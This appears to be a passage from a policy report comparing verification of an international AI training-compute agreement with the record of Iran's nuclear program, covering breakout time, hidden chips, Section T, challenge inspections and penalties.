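Better algorithms would shorten the run. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the example would change as follows:

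| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9.6 days | 33,000 | 43 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 days | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 26 hours | 3,700 | 5 MW |

The power figures use an estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The last column matters because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. On this trend, the power a site needs to match today's month-long run would fall below 10 megawatts in the third year. If newer chips also continued to do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, that would happen before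 the end of the second year.

Progress may also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would reduce the 29 days to four, possibly with little warning. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. A limit on only the number of operations would weaken every year, even if every state obeyed it.

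Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that letting chips exist at all may make breakout time too short. If states scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to prevent a breakout. That choice is reasonable if inspectors are watching the chips and can have them switched off, but it would be a poor one if a government expelled the inspectors before breaking out, because other states might have only days or weeks to respond.

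### Chips, power, data centers and staff

An honest hedger here means a state that obeys the limit but wants to be able to exceed it quickly if the agreement collapses or a rival cheats. Such a state would want a large supply of chips, but so would a state preparing for breakout and any company selling AI services. Epoch AI, a research organization, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the 100,000 in the example are half a percent of the total. Iran's 60 percent uranium attracted attention because it had almost no civil use, but another 100,000 chips would attract very little attention.

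Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while enriched uranium lasts much longer. A state that wanted to keep the option of breakout would have to keep buying chips, and its orders would look like ordinary replacements. A warehouse of unused new chips would be more revealing, because a company loses money on hardware it doesn't use. But the unused chips would be as consistent with hedging as with preparation for breakout.

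Electricity and buildings also do little to distinguish hedging from breakout. An honest hedger would secure spare power because new supply takes years to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, nearly all of which presumably serve ordinary customers.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. A country that was hedging would keep these people employed, as Iran apparently did with its Amad engineers, but companies would employ most of them anyway to run and improve permitted systems. A whole team moving from a company to a closed government site within a few weeks would deserve more attention than the size of its payroll. Even then, the team might be working on military software that the agreement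 allowed.

### Networking, research and stored models

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. Running a finished model, called inference, usually needs fewer chips to work together. The MIRI draft therefore lets inspectors restrict the speed of connections between chips so that a data center can do inference but not forbidden training. If a state declared a site for inference and then installed much faster connections than inference required, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

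An honest hedger would want fast connections, since adding them later would take time. A commercial operator might also have them because it bought a standard design, expects to serve larger models, or wants the option of renting the site for scientific computing. Since the hardware would be the same in each case, the best evidence of intent would be a connection that the operator had removed or disabled under the agreement and then quietly restored, which would require a decision.

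Research on training efficiency is harder still to interpret. A more efficient training method makes permitted models cheaper to train and also shortens breakout time. An honest hedger would pursue it for both reasons, and a firm would pursue it to save money. Researchers can also do much of the work through small experiments that are hard to detect from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such work, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organizations considered high-risk. The length of the list suggests that its authors don't expect any single method to be enough.

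The MIRI draft would require any monitored training run to use methods from an approved list, a check that does not depend on knowing what researchers intend. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, that would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research. But inspectors would see only the methods a developer chose to use in monitored runs, and a state saving a discovery for a later breakout would leave it out of those runs.

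Stored model weights are the closest counterpart to partly enriched uranium, because most of the training may already be done. Suppose that before the agreement took effect, a state had trained a model with 90 percent of the 10^26 operations in the example, and then kept it. The same 100,000 chips could supply the rest in about three days instead of 29. Real training does not divide this neatly, and a model at that stage might already be dangerous. Running the remaining tenth would far exceed the draft's ceiling on further training, but keeping the stored model would be legal.

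An honest hedger would keep its old models, but so would nearly everyone else, since the draft allows people to go on using them. Backup copies are normal too. A file would be somewhat more suspicious if it held both the finished weights and the records needed to resume training exactly where it stopped. But engineers routinely save such records in case a machine fails, and many would see no reason to delete them.

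### Acts that are hard to explain except as preparation

A large undeclared cluster would be the most serious sign outsiders could hope to find. The MIRI draft would give each state 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A state that was hedging honestly could keep the same chips in reserve in declared buildings without breaking the agreement.

But a state that feared an attack on its data centers might hide chips as a reserve. Iran may have hidden Fordow for the same reason. A state that did this would be breaking the rules, so it would no longer be an honest hedger, but it might not have decided to train anything. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also hide computers for purposes unrelated to AI training.

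Size would help to separate these cases, because a university department could break the rule with sixteen H100s through poor record-keeping, but nobody would assemble 50,000 fast-connected chips by mistake. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at the draft's assumed speeds the department would need two years to reach the ban's threshold with them.

Missing chips are weaker evidence than a hidden cluster. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million more to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, with the unknown owners holding hundreds of thousands of chips and perhaps millions. As with the few kilograms of uranium metal in Tehran, the amount that matters could be smaller than the margin of uncertainty.

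Disabled monitoring is alarming partly because a computation can finish so quickly. After Iran removed surveillance equipment in June 2022, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. Chips keep no comparable record of past computations, so if the cameras and meters at a site with 100,000 chips failed for seven hours, inspectors could not later tell from the chips whether someone had crossed the limit.

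But a dangerous act may not be a good guide to intent. Equipment fails, operators make mistakes, and Iran removed its monitors during a dispute over the terms of a nuclear deal. An honest hedger might threaten to suspend monitoring as a bargaining tactic. But it would have good reason to switch off the chips while the monitors were down and let someone confirm that they were off. A state that disabled monitoring while power meters showed the chips at full load would be much harder to excuse.

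How much a concealed purchase reveals about intent depends on what the law allows. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. A Chinese firm that hid an order under those rules might only want to run a business. Iraq, too, bought ordinary goods through front companies. The MIRI draft would presume approval for chip sales between its members, with tracking. That would remove most of the innocent reasons to hide a purchase, so hiding one would be stronger evidence after an agreement than before it.

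Rehearsals of a forbidden run would be stronger evidence of preparation for breakout than any amount of hardware. A team could keep up its skills by practicing on small models, but one preparing for breakout would want to test the full code and data on the full cluster, because some faults appear only at that scale. On 100,000 chips, any test lasting more than about four minutes would exceed 10^22 operations, so under the draft the team would have to report it in advance.

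Operators also run short, demanding tests on new machines to find faulty parts, and an honest hedger would too, so inspectors would need to know what the chips had been running. Generic test software would suggest maintenance, while a training program for a model a hundred times over the limit, with the data already loaded, would suggest that someone had at least planned the run.

None of these acts is as conclusive as an order to begin, and outsiders would still depend mainly on people to learn of such an order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. It took four years to learn of Iran's 2003 halt, and a similar delay would be far worse if the forbidden act took a month.

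### What computation does not leave behind

Iran's uranium left particles at Turquzabad, and measurements at Isfahan revealed a shortfall in Iran's accounts. Inspectors cannot check a training run in either way, because the chips look the same afterward and the run produces a file rather than a physical material.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favors nuclear arms control as a model for AI but notes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no established way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their answers, but their methods do not yet give evidence that the whole field would accept. Inspectors who obtained a suspicious model might therefore still disagree about what it could do.

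Copying makes model weights harder to account for than uranium. Taking a cylinder of uranium from a store leaves the store one cylinder short, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing. Inspectors could maintain continuity of knowledge for chips, but it would be almost meaningless for weights, because no inspection of declared sites can prove that there isn't another copy elsewhere.

A more basic difference is that AI training has no natural gap between civil and forbidden uses. No amount of training stands out as uranium enriched to 60 percent did. Companies have trained models above 10^24 operations to sell chatbots and write software, and many would want to do so again. A firm that broke the limit might be seeking profit, and even a completed breakout would not prove that a government wanted a weapon or a superintelligence.

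Private ownership makes intent harder to judge. Scholars argued about whose intentions mattered in Iran even though the state owned the nuclear work. Under a compute limit, a company might prepare a forbidden run without telling its government, or with quiet encouragement from one ministry. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for everyone in its territory. This settles who has broken the agreement, but other states may still not know whether the government ordered the run, tolerated it or knew nothing about it.

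The recent American agreement with AI companies would do little to settle such questions. In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in it legally compels the companies to change their behavior. They wrote that they "believe" each firm "should" adopt the controls, so an inspector could never show that a company had broken its promise.

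### What is easier to watch than a centrifuge

Advanced chips are much harder to make than centrifuges, which Iran learned to build at home. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip, or to halt production if tracking failed. (China has its own developing supply chain, as Scher and colleagues note, but they still think production can be monitored.)

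The Economist warned that enforcing limits on training may prove harder than tracking nuclear stockpiles, and that selling chips with built-in monitors could encourage secret chip-making, according to a Russian news item, *Economist признал ограничение развития ИИ сложнее контроля ядерных вооружений* (72news.ru). The second risk seems distant, since Koopmanschap and Barten argue that frontier chip factories are too large and complex to run in secret today. They expect this to change only if much simpler chips become good enough for forbidden training, and they think hidden data centers would evade inspectors before hidden factories did.

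Large data centers are also conspicuous, because they draw a great deal of power and their cooling equipment distinguishes them from warehouses. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Suppliers can help locate sites because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains. But developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which weakens any method that relies on finding one big building.

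A determined state might also put a data center underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce power on the scale that 100,000 H100s need, so a secret power supply is conceivable. It also says that some methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other construction. Without inspectors, other states would know as little about such a site as they do about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain.

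Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that as forbidden runs need less hardware, the search for hidden chips fails first. They also argue that the proposals they studied pay more attention to watching known chips. The IAEA had a similar weakness when it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before the 1991 war.

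If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, finding hidden ones would mostly be a problem at the start of an agreement, because the existing stock would age and nobody could replace it in secret. This is an advantage over uranium and a reason to begin early, while the number of untracked chips is still relatively small.

### For and against the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nonproliferation safeguards, US–Soviet arms treaties and nuclear test bans. He found that the strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failures, while weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control.

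Baker examined only the training of models on very large numbers of specialized chips with monitoring built into the hardware. He proposed two main preparations, which were to develop secure, affordable checks that protect private data and to start with a limited inspection system that states could later expand. Governments have accepted some intrusive checks before. Nearly all disclose the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

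His conclusion is persuasive within its scope, but much of the preparation has not been done. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on the chip mechanisms they would need, and estimated that development would take another two to five years. Their draft therefore relies on moving chips into declared sites with inspectors present.

The record Baker describes also includes only failures that someone discovered. Iran was following the Additional Protocol, part of the strongest nonproliferation system Baker describes, for some of the time it used the Turquzabad warehouse, yet inspectors went there only after Israel named it. Baker would probably say the system worked, since it includes tips from intelligence agencies and the site was used for storage rather than as an active weapons plant. An AI agreement would need tips that are as good and arrive sooner.

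*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but argues that models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights and that traditional treaties may be too slow. This is a strong objection to any plan for controlling finished models, but a weaker one to a limit on new training, because copying an old model doesn't supply the chips needed to train a better one.

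Others object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, takes this objection seriously but finds that writers often use the comparison in ways that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Iran's case can be useful in this way, because the questions outsiders asked about uranium (whether a hedger would do the same thing, who supplied a document, whether an absence of evidence means anything) also apply to chips.

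Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* rejects the comparison for a different reason, arguing that nuclear weapons are tools under human control, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to want such a system as a deterrent, though deterrence was part of the appeal of Iran's nuclear option. They might still hedge, because they could not be sure that their rivals believed it too.

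## Treaty rules that reduce the need to judge intent

A treaty can make a government's intentions matter less by banning particular acts, because other states then only have to show that the government broke the ban. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal tried this with weaponization, where Iran's purpose had been hardest to establish. The idea is older than the deal, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) traces the search for early and reliable warning signs back to a 1946 report on atomic energy.

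### Section T of the Iran deal

In Section T of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reprints, Iran accepted limits on four kinds of work that could help it develop a nuclear device. Section T bans outright simulating nuclear explosive devices on a computer and making or using neutron sources driven by explosives. The other two kinds of work involve dual-use equipment, either systems that set off an explosive at many points at once or fast cameras and X-ray machines that record explosions. Iran could work with this equipment only if the Joint Commission approved a non-nuclear use and the work was monitored. The commission consisted of the deal's eight parties: Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

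Inspectors had spent years trying to find out why Iran developed such detonation systems. Under Section T, they would only have needed to ask whether the commission had approved the systems. Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, noted that nobody had reported any approval. Yet Iran had acknowledged non-nuclear work of this kind in 2015 and had once bought two Russian high-speed cameras through a German broker. If Iran was still using the detonation systems or the cameras without approval, it was breaking the deal even if its purpose was innocent. Albright and Heinonen thought a breach was likely but could not show one.

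Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, whose author had confronted foreign governments over Iran's nuclear activities, calls this "an incredibly useful distinction". An official with evidence of banned work would have to protect the sources but not argue about what Iran intended.

The deal also restricted work on uranium metal, and this rule was tested. In February 2021 inspectors verified that Iran had made 3.6 grams of metal from natural uranium, according to the IAEA. Iran said it was developing reactor fuel, and a few grams of natural uranium are no use in a bomb. The experiment still violated the deal, and inspectors confirmed it within two days. But confirming the breach did not settle what to do about it, because Iran was already abandoning the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal.

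Section T still requires some judgment. It covers detonation systems "suitable for" a nuclear device, so experts can argue about suitability. It also defines the banned computer models by what they simulate, and a physicist can describe the same calculation as work on conventional munitions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* alleges that Iran broke this rule after 2016, but says cover stories for modelling are often hard to see through.

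### The dispute over who could check it

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited" for verifying Section T. He said Iran had promised in other sections of the deal to make declarations or allow access, but he saw no such promise in this one. He wanted the Joint Commission to clarify which technology the section covered and what inspectors could do (Murphy, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2017). Russia held that the IAEA had no authority to verify the section. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, replied that the parties needed "a common understanding of its terms" (Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, 2017).

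Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, argues that Russia had a weak case on the text, because the Security Council had asked the agency to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments and made no exception for Section T. Blanc also reports that the agency thought it could do 90 to 95 percent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use the deal's separate access procedure.

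Albright and Heinonen wanted Iran to declare its relevant sites and equipment so that inspectors could visit them routinely. Inspectors can visit Natanz without first accusing Iran of anything, and they thought Section T should work the same way. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also opposed the detailed list of equipment specifications that the agency wanted, because Iran could then claim that anything just below the thresholds was allowed.

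Routine visits would have been the better method for cameras and detonators, which must be kept somewhere, but they would have done little about computer modelling, which a scientist can do in any office.

In 2017 the agency said only that its monitoring of several commitments, including Section T, "continues". Albright and Heinonen complained that this did not show whether inspectors had visited any sites or merely read Iranian publications. The agency still used almost the same sentence in February 2021.

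### How Section T ended

Section T had no expiry date, unlike the limits on enrichment, but inspectors could check it for just over five years. On February 15, 2021, Iran gave the agency eight days' notice that it would stop the deal's transparency measures, including the access procedure (IAEA). The agency last verified Section T in February 2021, according to a table in its September 2025 report (IAEA).

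In 2024, when American and Israeli officials were looking into computer modelling by Iranian scientists, the nuclear deal still banned modelling nuclear devices, whether or not Ali Khamenei had ordered a bomb. But the United States had left the deal, and inspectors could no longer check compliance with the ban. In October 2025, Iran's Foreign Ministry declared all the deal's provisions "terminated", according to Iran Daily's *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival*.

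The parties had also agreed that the deal should not set a precedent for other states or for the NPT. That limits the deal's legal effect, but drafters of an AI agreement can still learn from it.

### Listed acts and declared purposes

An AI agreement could list acts that inspectors can recognize without knowing why someone did them, such as restoring a disabled connection between chips, running a large cluster with its monitors off, or rehearsing a forbidden run. The main advantage is speed, since a run that takes a month would finish long before a ten-year inquiry into motives.

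Blanc's worry about thresholds applies here too. If the agreement bans training above 10^24 operations, a state can train any number of models with 9 × 10^23 and learn something from each. A general ban on anything that "could contribute" to a forbidden system would close this gap, but it would bring back the argument about purpose. The agreement could use both, with penalties only for listed acts and at most questions and inspections for acts that only the general ban covers. It would also need a way to update the list quickly, because one written around today's training methods may soon be out of date.

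Requiring parties to declare a facility's purpose would help when the facility has both permitted and forbidden uses. Under the Iran deal, Iran had to declare the machines that made centrifuge rotors, and inspectors monitored whether it used them only for permitted work. In February 2021 the inspectors reported that Iran had also used the machines for activities the deal did not allow, and they could report this without working out what Iran wanted the extra centrifuges for.

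A data center operator could similarly declare that a site runs finished models for customers, and report any change in advance. The declaration is useful only if it is specific. "General cloud computing" would cover almost anything, and operators would have good commercial reasons to choose such a broad phrase. Inspectors should ask for measurable features, such as the speed of connections and the largest number of chips that may work on one job.

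### A full declaration at entry

The Iran deal began without a full account of Iran's weapons work. In effect, Iran received an amnesty without a confession.

An AI agreement could require each state to declare its chips, its large data centers, its past training runs above the limit and the models it kept. A declaration can be useful even if it is false. Blanc objects to an Iranian declaration because a state will lie, which is likely, but without Iran's 2003 declaration of its laboratory waste, inspectors would have had nothing to compare their later measurements with. Chips have serial numbers and sales records, so inspectors might detect a false inventory sooner.

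A company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them if declaring them means prosecution, and an amnesty would weaken that reason. If the agreement gave companies a few months to declare past purchases and training without penalty, hiding chips after that would be much harder to excuse. But an amnesty favors firms that broke export rules over competitors that obeyed them, and other companies may expect another amnesty later. States would also have to give up some legitimate grievances.

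On balance, the amnesty seems worthwhile, provided it covers only what a state declares. The agreement is meant to control future training, and a government cannot undo a training run that has already finished. The 2015 deal did not meet this condition, because Iran got the benefit without supplying the information.

### Monitoring, access and preserving the evidence

As long as continuous monitoring lasts, inspectors don't have to reconstruct what happened afterward. The Iran deal provided for instruments that measured enrichment in real time, electronic seals that transmitted their status, and up to 150 designated inspectors. This work was cheap for what it did. The IAEA put its annual cost, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million in 2025.

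For AI, much of the equivalent hardware does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for it. This is plausible for counting chips and checking cables. But periodic visits cannot show how the chips are used between visits, so inspectors would have to stay at the largest sites.

The agreement should also specify in advance what happens when monitoring fails. One option is to count unobserved chips as if they had run at full capacity. If 100,000 chips were unobserved for seven hours, other states would assume that they had done the 10^24 operations they were capable of and count these toward the limit, unless the operator could show that the power was off. This rule would be harsh on operators whose cameras failed by accident, but it would remove most of the advantage of disabling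 a camera deliberately.

Access on challenge deals with places that nobody declared. The Iran deal set out steps with deadlines:

1. The agency tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for an explanation.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it gives its reasons in writing and asks to visit. Iran may suggest another way to settle the matter.
3. If they have not agreed within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission has up to 7 days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
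4. Iran has 3 more days to do it.

The steps from the request to the visit add up to 24 days. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could supply the five votes needed, so neither Iran nor its partners could block a visit. After the United States left in 2018, the others had only four votes.

A 24-day delay was tolerable for uranium, which leaves particles that inspectors can find later. In the same time, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations, some 80 times the proposed limit. An AI agreement therefore needs either access within a day or two or a rule that the chips stop as soon as another state makes a challenge. A rival could abuse the second rule to impose costs at will. If the chips rent for an illustrative $2 an hour each, stopping them costs $4.8 million a day. The agreement might therefore allow each state only a few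 challenges a year and make it pay for those that find nothing.

These rules don't help if the state can remove evidence before inspectors arrive, as Iran did at Parchin. The access procedure had no specific penalty for altering a site under inquiry. An AI agreement could treat moving chips, wiping storage or rebuilding a hall after a challenge as a breach in itself. The breach would need to be as serious as the suspected offense, because otherwise a guilty state would be better off destroying the evidence. The rule would not cover a clean-up before the challenge. Inspectors would also have to specify what the operator must leave untouched, because data centers replace hardware all the time.

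Rules on moving AI chips need an exception for war. On June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material. A sensible compromise for chips would likewise let a state move them out of danger, but require it to report the move and show them to inspectors afterwards.

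Each rule has its own costs, and some of them fall on companies rather than on governments:

| Rule | Secrecy | Commerce | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed acts | Small, until someone has to prove innocence | Firms must avoid some useful research and tests | Foreigners help decide what domestic firms may do |
| Declared purposes | Reveals how each site works | Slows changes of use | Requires notice for ordinary upgrades |
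| Full declaration | Gives rivals a map, and possibly a target list | Exposes suppliers and customers | Opens military sites to questions |
| Continuous monitoring | May expose models and customer data | Adds equipment, staff and downtime | Puts foreigners permanently inside key industries |
| Access on challenge | May expose unrelated military work | Interrupts paying customers | Limits the right to refuse a visit |
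| No alterations during an inquiry | Keeps sensitive equipment in view | Delays repairs and replacements | Lets an accusation restrict a state's own property |

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Even clear rules leave questions of fact that someone must answer. Technical staff know the evidence best and have the least to gain from a particular answer. But they cannot impose penalties, and governments may not accept a verdict from officials they did not choose. A political board has that authority, though its members may vote with their allies. States' own intelligence services may learn of a violation first, but a state that relies on them alone is judging a dispute in which it has a stake.

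*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considered systems that would rely only on intelligence agencies or only on whistleblowers, among other arrangements. Either system could find a secret site that inspectors had missed, but wouldn't give an accused state much chance to answer. It would be better for intelligence services and whistleblowers to supply leads, technical staff to establish the facts, and a board to choose the response. The board should not be able to rewrite the staff's findings. In an agreement dominated by the United States and China, it also should not need the accused state's consent to act.

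The standard of proof should rise with the harm the response would cause. A credible lead is enough to ask a question. A visit requires specific written reasons, as in the Iran deal. A serious penalty should require evidence that a violation is much more likely than not, or that the state has blocked an inspection.

In its 2025 assessment, the IAEA faulted Iran for failing to give "technically credible explanations" of undeclared nuclear material and activities. Requiring such explanations is useful because inspectors can check them against the physical evidence, and the state usually knows more than the inspectors do. It can also be unfair, because officials may be too afraid to give the true explanation, as Iraqi scientists were over the missing anthrax. A failure to explain may therefore justify more inspections, but it does not prove that the state was preparing for breakout.

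Published findings should include the definition, the confidence level and the main dissent next to the headline, which the American summary of 2007 did not do. They should also describe what inspectors checked and how likely they were to notice a violation. The agency's one-sentence reports on Section T omitted both. More detail shows a violator where the monitoring is weak, so governments may need a fuller secret version. The public and secret versions should at least present the same conclusions in the same order.

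Intelligence from a rival needs stricter rules. Israel supplied some of the most important leads on Iran and also wanted a particular outcome. An AI agreement would have the same problem, and a false accusation could also delay a competitor's product. Inspectors should record who supplied each item and whether two reports share a source. They should use this material to decide where to look, but base penalties only on what they confirm themselves. The accused state should see enough to reply, though the supplier may then refuse to share its best evidence. These rules would leave some real violations unpunished, which is acceptable because a forged document does the most damage when it seems to settle the case.

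### Responses to an unanswered question

The IAEA took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019. Its Board demanded "essential and urgent actions" from Iran in June 2024, complained in November 2024 that Iran had not taken them (IAEA), found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and reported it to the Security Council in September 2026. Each step was defensible, but a process that takes seven and a half years is far too slow for AI.

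The steps can also interfere with each other. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. On November 20 the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day (IAEA). The agency handled the next step better, warning Iran in writing in January 2026 that without information and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted material.

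The strongest penalty in the 2015 deal was snapback. Any party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep sanctions relief in place, so a veto would end the relief instead of protecting Iran. When the Council voted on September 19, 2025, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

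Snapback solved the veto problem without requiring a judgment about intent, but a single party could trigger it on its own view of the facts, without a neutral finding. Iran had also said from the beginning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop observing the deal, so the penalty risked ending the limits it was meant to enforce. Snapback's legal effect is disputed. In the UN Security Council meeting transcript *Non-proliferation*, Britain says that Resolution 2231 remains in force, while a letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) calls snapback "legally and procedurally flawed" and says the resolution expired in October 2025.

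An AI agreement needs smaller, reversible penalties. After an ambiguous result, inspectors could count everything again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA usually responds to some ambiguous findings this way, though the agency calls it "time consuming and costly". If the question remained open, the board could limit the site's power supply, then shut down the suspect cluster, then suspend new chip deliveries to the country. Suspending deliveries would work slowly, as existing chips aged, and would hurt many firms that had done nothing wrong. But it would leave the inspectors in place, and the board could lift the suspension within a day once the state answered.

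### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely much less on treaties. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They think the leading powers are already in this position.

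Their proposal has the advantage of needing no agreement on inspections, so it could restrain a state that would never sign one. Sabotage may also do less harm than war. But the proposal depends on rivals recognizing a dangerous project in time. States would have to distinguish such projects from acceptable ones, as the proposal acknowledges, and that judgment proved very difficult in Iran's case.

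A weapon that seems to do little harm also makes mistakes more likely, because it lowers the probability of a breakout at which attacking seems worthwhile. Suppose officials believe that a cyberattack on an innocent data center would do only one forty-ninth of the harm of missing a breakout. Their threshold under the earlier formula is then 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2 percent, so they might attack even if they thought there was a 98 percent chance that the target was innocent. If the victim retaliated, the false alarm would do far more harm than they had assumed.

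Threats of sabotage would also make the evidence harder to interpret, as they have in Iran. A government that expects sabotage will hide and scatter its chips, and its rivals will become more suspicious as they find more hidden chips. The threat of sabotage might still deter a state from an open, unmistakable bid for dominance. But sabotage is a bad response to an unexplained warehouse, and an agreement should require states to use the challenge procedure before they consider it.

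### What a determined hedger could still do

A state could obey every rule described here and still stay close to breakout. It could buy chips each year and declare them all, build spare power capacity, employ the best researchers, keep its old models, and train new ones just under the limit. It could also write a detailed plan for a forbidden run, as long as nobody rehearsed it. Inspectors would know much about the state's capability but would have no violation to report.

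A stricter agreement could remove some of these options by capping the number of chips or making states delete the records needed to resume training old models. But many of the same chips and models serve ordinary customers, and a state that feared its rivals were cheating would be reluctant to sign. Negotiators will probably have to accept some hedging to get an agreement at all.

Treaty rules can slow a state's use of its latent capability. Iran ended the nuclear deal's extra inspections with eight days' notice. An AI agreement could require several months' notice before withdrawal, and keep the monitors running and the largest clusters under seal until the period ended. A government could still break the seals on the first day, but inspectors would see it commit an act listed in the agreement, and other states would not need to judge its intent.
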